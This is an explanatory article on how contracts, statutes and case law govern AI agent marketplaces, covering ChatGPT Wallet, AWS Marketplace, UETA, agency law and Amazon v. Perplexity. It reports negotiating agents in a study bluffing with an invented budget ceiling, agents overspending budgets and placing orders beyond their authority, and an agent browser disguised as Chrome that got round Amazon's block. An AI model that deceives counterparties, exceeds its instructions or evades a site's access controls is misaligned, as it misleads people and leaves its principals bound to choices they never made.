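# Private contracts as the governance layer for AI agent marketplaces

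## What is an AI agent marketplace, and what contracts hold it together?

An AI agent marketplace is a venue where software agents trade on behalf of people and firms, or where sellers offer the agents themselves for hire. Both kinds existed by late 2026. That June, Visa connected its payment network to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, so that the chatbot could pay at potentially any merchant that accepts Visa (Fortune, 2026). In November, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, began letting corporate customers give agents a budget and have them shop for software. Most of the rules that apply to such agents come from contracts between companies or between a company and its users, and comparatively few come from legislation about AI.

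An *AI agent* is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, towards a goal someone has given it. AWS's marketplace documentation page *AI agent products* gives a similar definition and contrasts agents with traditional software, which follows fixed rules. The *principal* is the person or firm for whom the agent acts. The *agent provider* is the company that builds or runs the agent, whether or not it developed the underlying model. OpenAI runs agents on its own models, while a small travel startup would more likely rent a model from a developer such as OpenAI. "Agent" and "principal" are also old terms in the law of agency, which concerns people who act for other people. Using these terms for software does not mean that a court would apply that law to it.

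### Venues where agents trade, and catalogues of agents

AWS Marketplace is the clearest business example of a venue where agents trade. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes an agent that is building a company website and needs a sign-in service. Before the November update, the agent might have had to stop until someone approved the purchase. Now the company can authorise it in advance to buy certain products. The company sets the budget and decides which purchases still need a person's approval. Matt Yanchyshyn, the AWS vice president in charge of the marketplace, said the buyer is responsible for these controls.

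It is not yet clear how much purchasing companies will hand over to agents. A company may let an agent buy a tool but still want its IT staff to check how the vendor handles data. In a June 2026 survey by the review site G2, 39% of business software buyers said these security reviews caused the most delay after they had chosen a vendor. An executive at Vanta, a compliance firm that works with AWS on the reviews, told Shao that agents would make small, frequent purchases on their own, but that deals of seven figures or more would always involve a human.

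For consumers, the nearest equivalent is ChatGPT. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called dots, pay with American Express, Mastercard and Visa cards. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), but OpenAI first offered the wallet only to US subscribers of its Pro plan. ChatGPT is a looser kind of marketplace than AWS's, since dots buy from merchants' own websites and no single operator runs both sides of the sale. On the marketplace run by the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, by contrast, agents hire one another and settle the payments themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

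OKX's venue is therefore also a catalogue, the other kind of marketplace, where agents themselves are for sale. AWS (2025) opened a catalogue inside the same AWS Marketplace in July 2025. Customers search it in plain language and buy agents from AWS's partner companies. In its seller terms, AWS defines an offering as any content or services that a seller offers on the marketplace, which is broad enough to cover agents as well as ordinary software.

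ChatGPT also has a catalogue of GPTs, customised versions of the chatbot that users build and share. Since 10 November 2026, businesses can also set up Business Agents that talk with customers, starting with US online shops and service businesses, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*. Sharing a GPT is not quite the same as hiring it out, but the operator has much the same control over the listing. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, the company may reject or remove any GPT at any time, for any reason, without notice.

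The two kinds of marketplace raise different contract questions. Where agents trade, the hard questions are what the principal authorised and who pays when the agent gets it wrong. A catalogue raises the familiar problems of buying a product from a stranger, complicated by the fact that the product keeps acting after the sale.

The contracts also depend on who controls the marketplace. Amazon and Facebook Marketplace are two-sided markets, in which one operator brings consumers and businesses together. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which presents an open-source environment for studying trade between agents, starts from such platforms and examines what happens when users delegate searching and buying to software. In *The Agentic Economy*, Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) envision assistant agents working for consumers and service agents working for businesses, and they see a possible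 tension between walled gardens and an open web of agents. In a walled garden, one operator can hold all users to a single *platform contract*, the standard terms it sets. On an open web, the buyer's agent and the seller's agent may have no contract in common until they make one. AWS is close to a walled garden. ChatGPT Wallet extends to the open web, where some companies refuse to take part. Amazon, for example, stops agents from buying on its platform, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

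### One trip, six contracts

PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) distinguishes approving a budget from consenting to every choice an agent makes within it. Its example is a user who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent could book a non-refundable fare or a hotel an hour from the beach and still stay within that budget.

Behind the booking stands a *contract stack*, meaning all the separate contracts that bear on a single agent transaction.

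| Parties | Usual document | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent provider | Terms of use, with extra terms for agents and wallets | What the agent may do and who answers for it |
| Agent provider and model developer | API or services agreement | Access to the model, permitted uses, some legal claims |
| Merchant and platform | Product feed and commerce terms | How the merchant's listings reach users and their agents |
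| Merchant and payment processor | Merchant services agreement | Fees, payouts and who bears a reversed payment |
| User and card issuer | Cardholder agreement | Repayment and disputed charges |
| User and merchant | Fare rules, hotel booking conditions | The trip itself: price, changes, cancellation, refunds |

A single row can hold several documents. For example, OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for individual users, business customers, merchants' product feeds, businesses with a profile in ChatGPT, and the wallet. It also lists policies on commerce and on business agents.

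Under section 14 of the Service terms, a user who gives the job to a dot is responsible for the dot's actions and for transactions it makes on the user's behalf. The user must also give clear instructions, set suitable limits, review what the dot does, monitor the account, and promptly raise any errors with the bank or payment provider.

For now the wallet keeps this burden manageable by requiring the user to approve each purchase. According to Constantin, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then confirms with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number, so that neither the agent nor the airline sees the real one. A flight and a hotel from two merchants would take two approvals. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely and set limits by amount, category or period. Section 14 will matter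 much more then, because users will be responsible for choices they never saw.

With a dot, there is no separate contract between agent provider and model developer, because OpenAI is both. The travel startup does need one for its agent, because it buys access to OpenAI's model through an API, the interface by which one company's software calls another's. Under OpenAI's *Business terms*, the startup is responsible for all activity on its account, including what its own customers do through its app. The terms also give the startup an *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims, for cases where someone alleges that the model's output infringes intellectual property. This might help if the agent reproduced somebody's photographs, but it would not help a traveller whose ticket was booked to the wrong city.

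The airline and the hotel may also have a contract with OpenAI. OpenAI's merchant feed terms cover the product information a merchant submits, and make the merchant responsible for anyone who submits it on the merchant's behalf. They don't cover the sale. Merchants keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service, so the user's rights over the trip come from the fare rules and the hotel's conditions. PYMNTS reports that retailers such as Target already treat an agent's choices as the customer's own, although only 23% of US consumers trust AI to handle payments.

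A processor such as Stripe or Adyen then handles the card payment for the merchant. The processor's agreement normally makes the merchant bear the loss from a *chargeback*, the reversal of a card payment through the card network's dispute procedure. OpenAI has warned that risk systems can flag a legitimate agent purchase as fraud, so a booking that the user approved may still fail at this step.

The user's agreement with the card issuer governs disputed charges. Under the June arrangement between Visa and OpenAI, users would set spending caps and restrict merchants while Visa handled fraud detection, chargebacks and refunds, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). WCCB Charlotte's *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* describes concern among banks about the fraud claims that could follow if an agent buys the wrong item or a customer denies having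 authorised the purchase.

Contracts in the stack can also conflict. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines said it would block agents from booking tickets. Suppose the best flight within the $3,000 is United's. The user's contract with OpenAI may allow the user to authorize a dot to buy the ticket, and the wallet provides a way to pay. But United bans the purchase, whether it enforces the ban through its website terms, technical filters or both.

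OpenAI's Service terms take precedence over the user's other agreements with OpenAI if they conflict, but they cannot override an airline's conditions. They contain only a notice that third-party terms may also apply to a transaction. The user deals with both companies and has to resolve the conflict between their terms, most likely by booking the flight by hand.

### Private rules and where they stop

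Lawyers call this sort of arrangement *private ordering*, meaning that private parties make and enforce the rules instead of legislatures and regulators. OpenAI's power to remove GPTs is a small example, since the company writes the rule, judges whether a GPT has broken it, and carries out the penalty.

Almost every document in the trip example is an *adhesion contract*, a set of standard terms that one side offers take-it-or-leave-it. A traveller cannot strike out section 14. Large corporate buyers are better placed to negotiate, and some of their purchases will rest on a *bilateral contract*, an agreement negotiated between two parties for one deal or relationship. OpenAI's standard terms make the user responsible for the agent, the startup for its customers, and the merchant for whoever submits its listings. Terms drafted by one side can be expected to put responsibility on the other,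 and that is not by itself a reason for a court to set them aside.

*Privity* is the principle that a contract gives rights to, and puts duties on, only its parties. A traveller who uses the startup's agent has no contract with the model developer for that booking, so the developer's promises to the startup are of little direct use to the traveller. Section 14 also does not bind the card issuer, which handles a disputed charge under its own agreement and the card network's rules. If the trip is for two, the agent may send a hotel the passport details of a friend who has agreed to none of these terms.

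Contracts are also limited by *mandatory rules*, legal rules that the parties cannot contract out of. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, for instance, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and the bank cannot raise that limit in its contract. The limit does not settle the harder question of whether a purchase counts as unauthorised when the cardholder's own agent went beyond its instructions.

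The usual explanation for why regulation lags is that a legislature needs months or years to pass a law that applies only within its borders, while an operator can change its terms for every user on the day a product ships. OpenAI, for example, updated its Service terms on the day the wallet launched. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), US Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on agents six weeks after Visa's move into ChatGPT, and the bill would still leave a federal standards agency to identify or develop ways to verify an agent's authority.

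### The three jobs of a governance layer

A governance layer is the set of rules and procedures that keeps a market in order. Whoever runs it has to set rules, detect breaches, and then compensate the people harmed or penalize those at fault.

Contracts work best for setting rules. A company can cap its agent's budget on AWS Marketplace without waiting for legislation. But the rules vary in quality. Section 14 requires "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which leaves unclear whether someone booking a holiday should read the fare conditions or just check the total. Companies that can negotiate can seek more precise terms. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)*, a law firm's guide, describes clauses that require a vendor to keep audit logs, detect outputs outside expected limits, and pause or retrain the model when such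 outputs occur. The guide offers drafting advice but no figures on how often customers obtain these clauses or how well they work.

Detecting a breach is harder, because the evidence is spread across several companies. Fortune gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the agent provider has the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Even if each record is accurate, nothing in them connects the charge to the task. ChatGPT Wallet helps with this problem for its own purchases, because each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. A vendor's audit log can also help, but a contract for access to it covers only the customer who signed, not the retailer.

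An operator can sanction a GPT by removing it from the platform, and Morgan Lewis describes "kill-switch" rights that let a customer suspend an agent immediately, even if the vendor disagrees. These measures stop further harm but don't compensate anyone for past harm. A traveller who wants money back will probably turn to the merchant or the card issuer. Wallet users keep their card's protections for eligible disputes, and Constantin gives the example of a defective item. An agent's poor choice doesn't fit that example well, because the non-refundable fare is what the airline advertised and the user approved it with a fingerprint.

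## Can an AI agent bind the person it acts for?

An AI agent can usually bind the person it acts for. US statutes have let software make contracts for its users since about 2000, and a purchase that matches the user's instructions raises few legal problems. Purchases the user did not want are harder. These should be rare while users approve each payment, as ChatGPT Wallet requires, and more common once agents buy without asking. *Agentic commerce*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, describes a study in which agents shopping for a mobile phone went well over the user's maximum budget 10% of the time, and closer to 20% when the budget was mid-range.

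### What the statutes say

The main US text is a model statute, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's commentary *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025). Under UETA's section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents did or saw the terms. An *electronic agent* is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person reviewing it. The drafters were thinking of online bookshops and of carmakers' computers that reorder parts, but they also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and left courts free to read the definition to cover them.

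Under Section 9, an electronic record, such as an order, is attributable to a person if it was "the act of the person". In their official comments, the Commissioners count the actions of a person's electronic agent as the person's own, because they regard the agent as a tool.

Even when the order is attributed to a person, section 9 of UETA leaves its legal effect to the circumstances and other law, and section 14 leaves the terms to ordinary contract law. UETA allows a contract to form without human involvement, but it does not settle whether a mistaken order stands or whether an agent's click accepts one-sided terms.

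The Commissioners explain that the human intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". Proskauer points out that this assumes the programmer and the user want the same thing. That is a safe assumption when a company programs its own ordering system. But an agent provider could design its agent to favour a merchant it has a deal with, even when that merchant's offer is worse for the user. Proskauer doubts that such a mismatch would be enough to move responsibility from the user to the provider, but thinks a larger one could raise harder questions in court.

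The federal E-SIGN Act similarly bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition is nearly circular for a disputed purchase, because the dispute is about whether the action is legally attributable to the user. The condition matters most in New York, whose own electronic signature law has no provision on electronic agents. Proskauer suggests that a New York court might apply E-SIGN or look to UETA for guidance.

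The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations commission on trade law (UNCITRAL), sets rules for attributing an automated system's actions, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, any procedure the parties have agreed on determines whose action it was. If they have none, the action belongs to the person who used the system to take it. UNCITRAL's guide to the law lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Attribution cannot be denied solely because the outcome was unexpected.

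Article 8, which countries may leave out, limits this rule. The other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. But the article applies "unless otherwise agreed", so the parties can override it by contract.

The Model Law therefore leaves a great deal to private contracts. According to the guide, the agreed procedure in article 7 can come from the rules of a platform that both sides have accepted. An operator could use its platform contract to decide who is treated as having made a purchase and who bears the cost if the purchase was unexpected. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains standard terms for such contracts, drafted for the European Law Institute, which had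 not approved them as of May 2026.

### Authority when the agent is software

An agent's act can bind the principal in three ways under agency law. The agent has *actual authority* when the principal's words or conduct lead it to reasonably believe that it may act. It has *apparent authority* when the principal has led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent may act. *Ratification* happens when the principal accepts an unauthorised act afterwards.

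In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood describe a whiskey bar manager who runs the menu and orders mocktail supplies in January. Nobody told the manager to buy them, but the job implies the authority to do so. Suppose the owner then bans such orders without telling the distributor. The manager no longer has actual authority, but the distributor can still rely on the manager's apparent authority.

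Agency law is awkward to apply when the agent is software. Actual authority depends partly on what the agent reasonably believed, so a court would probably have to consider instead what a sensible reader of the prompt would have understood. A human agent who exceeds their authority may be personally liable, but an AI agent cannot be, so the loss has to fall on the user, the merchant or the provider.

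Stern and Greenwood suggest that the provider might be the user's legal agent, depending on its terms and on how the user set up the software. It would then owe the user a fiduciary duty to act in the user's best interests. Some providers state in their terms that there is an agency relationship. Others may prefer to call themselves independent contractors because the duty is so demanding.

Treating the software as a tool avoids these puzzles, but it can be harder on the user. Agency law releases a principal when the agent exceeded its authority and the other side had no good reason to believe it was authorised, whereas someone who sends an order with a faulty tool is still treated as having sent it. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) combines the two approaches, reading UETA and E-SIGN to make an automated contract valid only if the user authorised the system and it stayed within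 its authorised scope. That would be a useful protection, but the wording of UETA's sections 9 and 14 contains no such limit.

### One mug, 100 mugs

Suppose a buyer lets an agent use a saved card without approving each purchase and tells it to buy one mug, but the agent orders 100 from an online shop at $12 each. Under section 14 of UETA, a contract can form without human review, and section 9 attributes the order to the buyer. The shop has a claim for $1,200 unless another rule defeats it.

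The agent had actual authority to buy one mug. The result might differ if the buyer had asked it to "stock the office kitchen", because Gervais and Nay argue that a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. Users can also write unclear prompts without noticing. Proskauer imagines a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and receives 101 two-packs. A person would have understood the request, so the user has a good argument that the agent had no authority to buy that many.

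Apparent authority depends on what the shop could see. If the buyer linked the agent to an account at the shop, the buyer presented it as able to place orders. A shop that supplies cafés would see nothing strange in an order for 100 mugs, while a gift shop whose customer has only bought single items might have reason to check. If the agent works through the buyer's own browser, the order may look as if the buyer placed it personally, which gives the shop even less reason to ask about authority.

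The buyer can still lose the argument after delivery by ratifying the purchase. Selling the spare mugs after learning of the error probably ratifies it, while promptly offering to return them does not. For a company, ratification can be harder to avoid. In *Agentic...Zombies?*, the contracts scholar Hoffman describes a purchasing agent that completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, through a configuration error, accepts a clause making the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. Hoffman thinks the suppliers could argue that the company ratified everything, including the clause nobody read. The company would answer that it did not know about the clause, and the suppliers would call this wilful blindness.

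Section 10 of UETA lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must give prompt notice, return the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The parties cannot contract out of this protection. If the buyer had typed "100" on the shop's website, and the site had no confirmation page, the buyer could probably send the mugs back.

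But the buyer typed nothing wrong. The Commissioners' comments limit this protection to human error and class a mistake by an electronic agent as a "system error". The comments also give the example of a buyer's computer that changes an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, which looks much like the mug order. Even in that example, the buyer gets relief only through an error-checking procedure that both sides had agreed to use, or through the general law of mistake.

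A buyer and a shop might agree on a procedure that requires a second confirmation for any order above ten items. If the buyer's agent followed the procedure and the shop did not, the buyer could get out of the order if the procedure would have caught the error. Few buyers will have made such an agreement with a shop, but a marketplace could include the procedure in its platform contract.

A buyer might instead argue that an agent run by OpenAI is "the electronic agent of another person", so that a badly worded prompt counts as an error in dealing with that agent. This reading does not fit the rest of the section well, because the buyer has to notify the "other person" and return what that person supplied. That suggests the "other person" is the shop, which did not provide the agent.

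The buyer's remaining argument is mistake. In the US, a buyer can usually escape a contract based on a one-sided mistake by showing that the seller had reason to know of the mistake and that the buyer did not bear the risk of it. The gift shop is again in a weaker position than the café supplier. A court might still put the risk on a buyer who chose to let an agent spend without approval. Under Article 8 of the Model Law, a court would similarly ask what the shop should have known, unless the shop's terms excluded that article.

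So the buyer probably owes $1,200 if the order looked normal to the shop. The buyer would try the shop's returns policy or a card dispute before going to court. The buyer could also bring a claim against the agent provider, but terms such as OpenAI's make users responsible for what their agents buy.

### How courts have handled machine errors

The leading case on mistakes by trading software is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but overlooked a related update, and its trading program could no longer read prices from other exchanges. Orders on the exchange thinned out, which triggered an automatic process that bought ether, a cryptocurrency, at the best available price to close the positions of two customers trading on borrowed funds.

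That price came from B2C2, a trading firm. Its software normally calculated prices from the orders on the exchange. A director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed in a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether for times when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin in 13 trades, at around 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

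Quoine lost the contract claim. It had argued that the trades were void because the two customers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew, or should have known, about it. But nobody at B2C2 was aware of the trades when they happened, so the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind from the time of programming until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to profit from that. They accepted the trial judge's finding that the price was mainly there to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. They also held that the customers had been wrong about how the platform would work, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

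Quoine might have won with a better-drafted contract. It had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court found that no term of the contract allowed it to do so. The terms that B2C2 relied on described a filled order as irreversible.

The court's reasoning depends on B2C2's software being *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The judges could work backwards from the trades to Boonen's decision to enter the number 10. With an agent built on a language model, there may be no such decision to find. The model's developer, the agent provider and the buyer all influenced the mug order, but none of them chose 100. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on Singapore law, also finds it unclear whose mental state matters. Hoffman, in *Cross-Examining Agentic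 Commercial Agents*, agrees that determinism made *Quoine* relatively easy. Asking the agent later would not resolve this, because it would compose a new answer each time. The same problem makes it difficult to use agents' logs as evidence.

Part of *Quoine* still applies. The court was willing to consider what "the person running the algorithm" learned before the contract was made. Suppose the mug shop's owner notices that agents often order 100 mugs by mistake, and sets the shop's agent to accept these orders and refuse returns. The owner knows about the mistake and is exploiting it, whether or not the software is deterministic.

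*Quoine* is much less help if no person at the shop knew of the mistake and the only sign of knowledge is in the shop's agent, for example if the agent labels the order a probable error in its working notes but accepts it anyway. A court could hold the shop to what a reasonable shopkeeper would have noticed. That seems the most workable answer, but it would go beyond the majority's focus on the programmer. UNCITRAL considered a rule on how to establish a person's state of mind when a system acts for them, but left the matter to judges.

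Dishonesty raises the same problem. Gervais and Nay had two AI agents negotiate a software licence in 100 simulated sessions. All ended in agreement, and the agents regularly used tactics not in their prompts, such as inventing a budget ceiling. Gervais and Nay argue that agency law generally holds a principal responsible for misrepresentations an agent makes within its authority. A simulation cannot show how often agents do this in real trade, but a company that sends an agent to negotiate should expect that it may bluff.

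Tribunals have had less trouble with what a company's own software tells its customers. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a refund that its chatbot had promised contrary to the airline's published policy. Hoffman recounts that Air Canada argued the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for what appeared there. TinyFish's *The load bearing word* notes that this was a tort case and did not concern how contracts are formed. The case is a warning to businesses that use chatbots to deal with customers, but it is of limited use to a shop seeking payment for 100 mugs.

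### Can there be a contract without minds?

These disputes rest on a disagreement about what makes a contract. US law students learn the *objective theory*, under which people are bound by what their words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person, whatever they privately meant. The standard example is *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), in which the court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had signed as a joke.

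Gervais and Nay argue that an AI agent's lack of a mind does not matter, because contract law has never required proof of an inner mental state. The agent's outward act need only be attributable to someone who can be held to it, and deploying the agent provides that link. They add that principals are often better placed than the other side to understand the systems they use. That is plausible for a company with a purchasing department, but less so for a person who buys mugs through ChatGPT from a retailer that deals with thousands of agents a day.

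Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, thinks that AI shows what is wrong with the theory. In the example that Hoffman recounts, one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. If outward signs are all that matters, the two models have made a contract.
2. Words mean something only if they have an intentional source. Clouds that happened to spell out a sentence would not be telling anyone anything, and the models' outputs are no different.
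3. Even if the words do have a meaning, the reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respecting people's choices and protecting those who rely on a promise, all concern the mental states of persons.
4. There is therefore no reason to enforce the models' deal, and outward signs cannot be all that matters.

The second premise is the most contestable, but the argument can hold without it because it depends mostly on the third. Toomey's alternative, taken from the legal scholar Larry Solan, is that outward signs are evidence of what people really agreed. On this view, Zehmer lost because courts cannot trust a convenient explanation given afterwards.

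Gervais and Nay could accept Toomey's conclusion about two models that act for nobody, since neither model has a principal to bind. They also use "objective" differently from Toomey. Cohen, in *The Objective Theories of Contract and the Role of Fault*, distinguishes four objective theories in contract law. Toomey defends a version that treats outward signs as evidence of intent, while Gervais and Nay rely on the traditional version, in which the parties' words and conduct decide the matter. Their real disagreement with Toomey is about agents that people have deployed. Toomey would enforce an agreement between two people to accept whatever a model produces, because the people themselves agreed to it.

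Hoffman broadly accepts Toomey's theory but thinks it rests on an easy example. In the disputes likely to reach a court, people will have authorised the agent but not the particular transaction. In the mug order, for instance, the buyer sent the agent shopping but never agreed to accept whatever number it picked. Hoffman also objects that Toomey gives too little weight to UETA, which already attributes the agent's acts to its user. Toomey replies that this attribution is a fiction and needs its own justification.

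Hoffman offers several reasons to make the buyer pay. Suppliers rely on agents' orders when they ship goods, and litigating what each user really wanted would be expensive. Companies would also deploy agents more recklessly if "my agent did it, not me" were a good defence. These reasons are strong once the shop has packed and posted 100 mugs, but weaker if the buyer cancels within a minute, before anyone at the shop has seen the order. Toomey's doubts are strongest in that case, yet the order is just as attributable to the buyer under UETA.

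Hoffman also criticizes Gervais and Nay on the ground that, even in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the person enforcing the deal had to believe it was serious, so the test was never wholly about outward signs. And showing that an agent bound its principal does not establish what the principal is bound to. When a term is ambiguous, courts sometimes ask what the parties understood by it. In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, a contract for goods arriving on the ship *Peerless* was ambiguous because two ships had that name. Two agents that close a deal overnight may have no earlier dealings or trade custom to show what they meant by such a term. A court might then have to void the contract for lack of agreement, even if both agents had full authority to make it.

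## Can a website's terms keep an agent out?

A website's terms can forbid customers from sending an agent, but they do not automatically bind the agent's maker. The leading dispute is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US federal case about Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Amazon objects to this even when the user has asked for it.

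### Amazon's warnings and the March injunction

Amazon's Conditions of Use, its contract with shoppers, prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", according to Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping*. It is debatable whether this covers an AI assistant that buys something for a shopper. The conditions also contain Agent Terms, which Amazon reads as requiring every agent to identify itself.

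The dispute began before Comet existed. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written for Amazon, Kaba (2025) alleged that in November 2024 Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts. Amazon says Perplexity stopped and agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's assistant using the store in a browser that identified itself as Google Chrome. Browsers normally send each site a line of text, the *user-agent string*, that identifies the browser. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

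Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got round it, according to Amazon's complaint, which the marketing news site PPC Land summarised. Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September, sent Kaba's letter on 31 October, and sued in November.

Amazon based its lawsuit on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute, not on its Conditions of Use. Under the federal Act, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The loss was easy to show because Amazon's staff had spent time building tools to detect and block Comet. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* quotes the judge as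 calling the evidence on this "essentially undisputed".

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* explains that Chesney followed *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which a company kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' permission after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in that case that the users' consent did not override Facebook's refusal. The appeals court paused Chesney's injunction on 17 March, the day it was to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

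### The user enters and the assistant is a tool

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The panel started with the wording of the Act, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer. It read "whoever" as a person or company and "access" as entering a computer system, then considered who enters Amazon's system.

When a user asks Perplexity's assistant to find a product, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions on where to go next, which the browser carries out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the clearest account of this process is in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others. The panel concluded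 that the user accesses Amazon and that the assistant, "however advanced", is the user's tool.

Power Ventures was different because its own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The California claim failed for the same reason, although that statute defines access more broadly. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If using an agent against a site's wishes were unauthorised access, ordinary shoppers might be committing a crime.

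Amazon also had to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It argued, among other things, that the assistant might not choose the best price or product. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the panel found this evidence weak and abstract. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and that the court refused on 10 September.

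The decision is narrow. It concerned a preliminary injunction, so the panel only judged who was likely to win on the evidence so far. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel as saying that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The panel left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the assistant does. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through "private terms of service for its users". It also did not order Amazon to serve Comet's users.

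Much also depends on where the software runs. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse, an agent Meta launched in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud. If that machine contacts Amazon directly, Meta looks more like Power Ventures than Perplexity does. A shopper would hardly notice whether an agent connects from the cloud or from the shopper's own computer, so this is an odd basis for a legal distinction. It also gives providers a reason to route traffic through the user's computer, whether or not that is safer.

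Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court on 21 September. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), it accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. New evidence about how Comet works could matter a good deal, since the panel tied its holding to the record before it. But Constantin says Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law.

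### Reaching a provider that has not signed

The panel's view of the assistant resembles UETA's treatment of electronic agents as their users' tools. If the user is the one shopping, then it is also the user who breaks Amazon's rules. Amazon took a similar position in the popup it showed to people who sent Muse to its store, where it described the Conditions of Use as terms "to which our customers have agreed".

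Amazon can close a customer's account for breaking its terms on agents, but it has little else to gain from enforcing them against customers. Someone who buys a kettle through Comet pays the normal price, so Amazon's loss would be hard to quantify. Suing customers is also bad business. The identification rule binds the customer, but Perplexity decides what Comet sends as its user-agent string, and the customer may not know that the string exists.

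Perplexity is not a party to the shopper's contract with Amazon, so under the doctrine of privity Amazon cannot enforce that contract against it. Treating Perplexity as the shopper's legal agent would not change this, because an agent who openly makes a contract for a named principal does not normally become a party to it. Amazon therefore needs another legal basis for a claim against Perplexity.

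**Contracts with the agent's provider.** Amazon's simplest contract claim would have rested on Perplexity's 2024 Prime accounts, because a company that opens one accepts the Prime terms. Perplexity's alleged promise to stay away until the two companies reached an agreement might also count as a contract, but Amazon would have to show that it gave something in return or reasonably relied on the promise. Providers that need a site's developer tools are easier to bind by contract, since the site can ban agents in its developer agreement.

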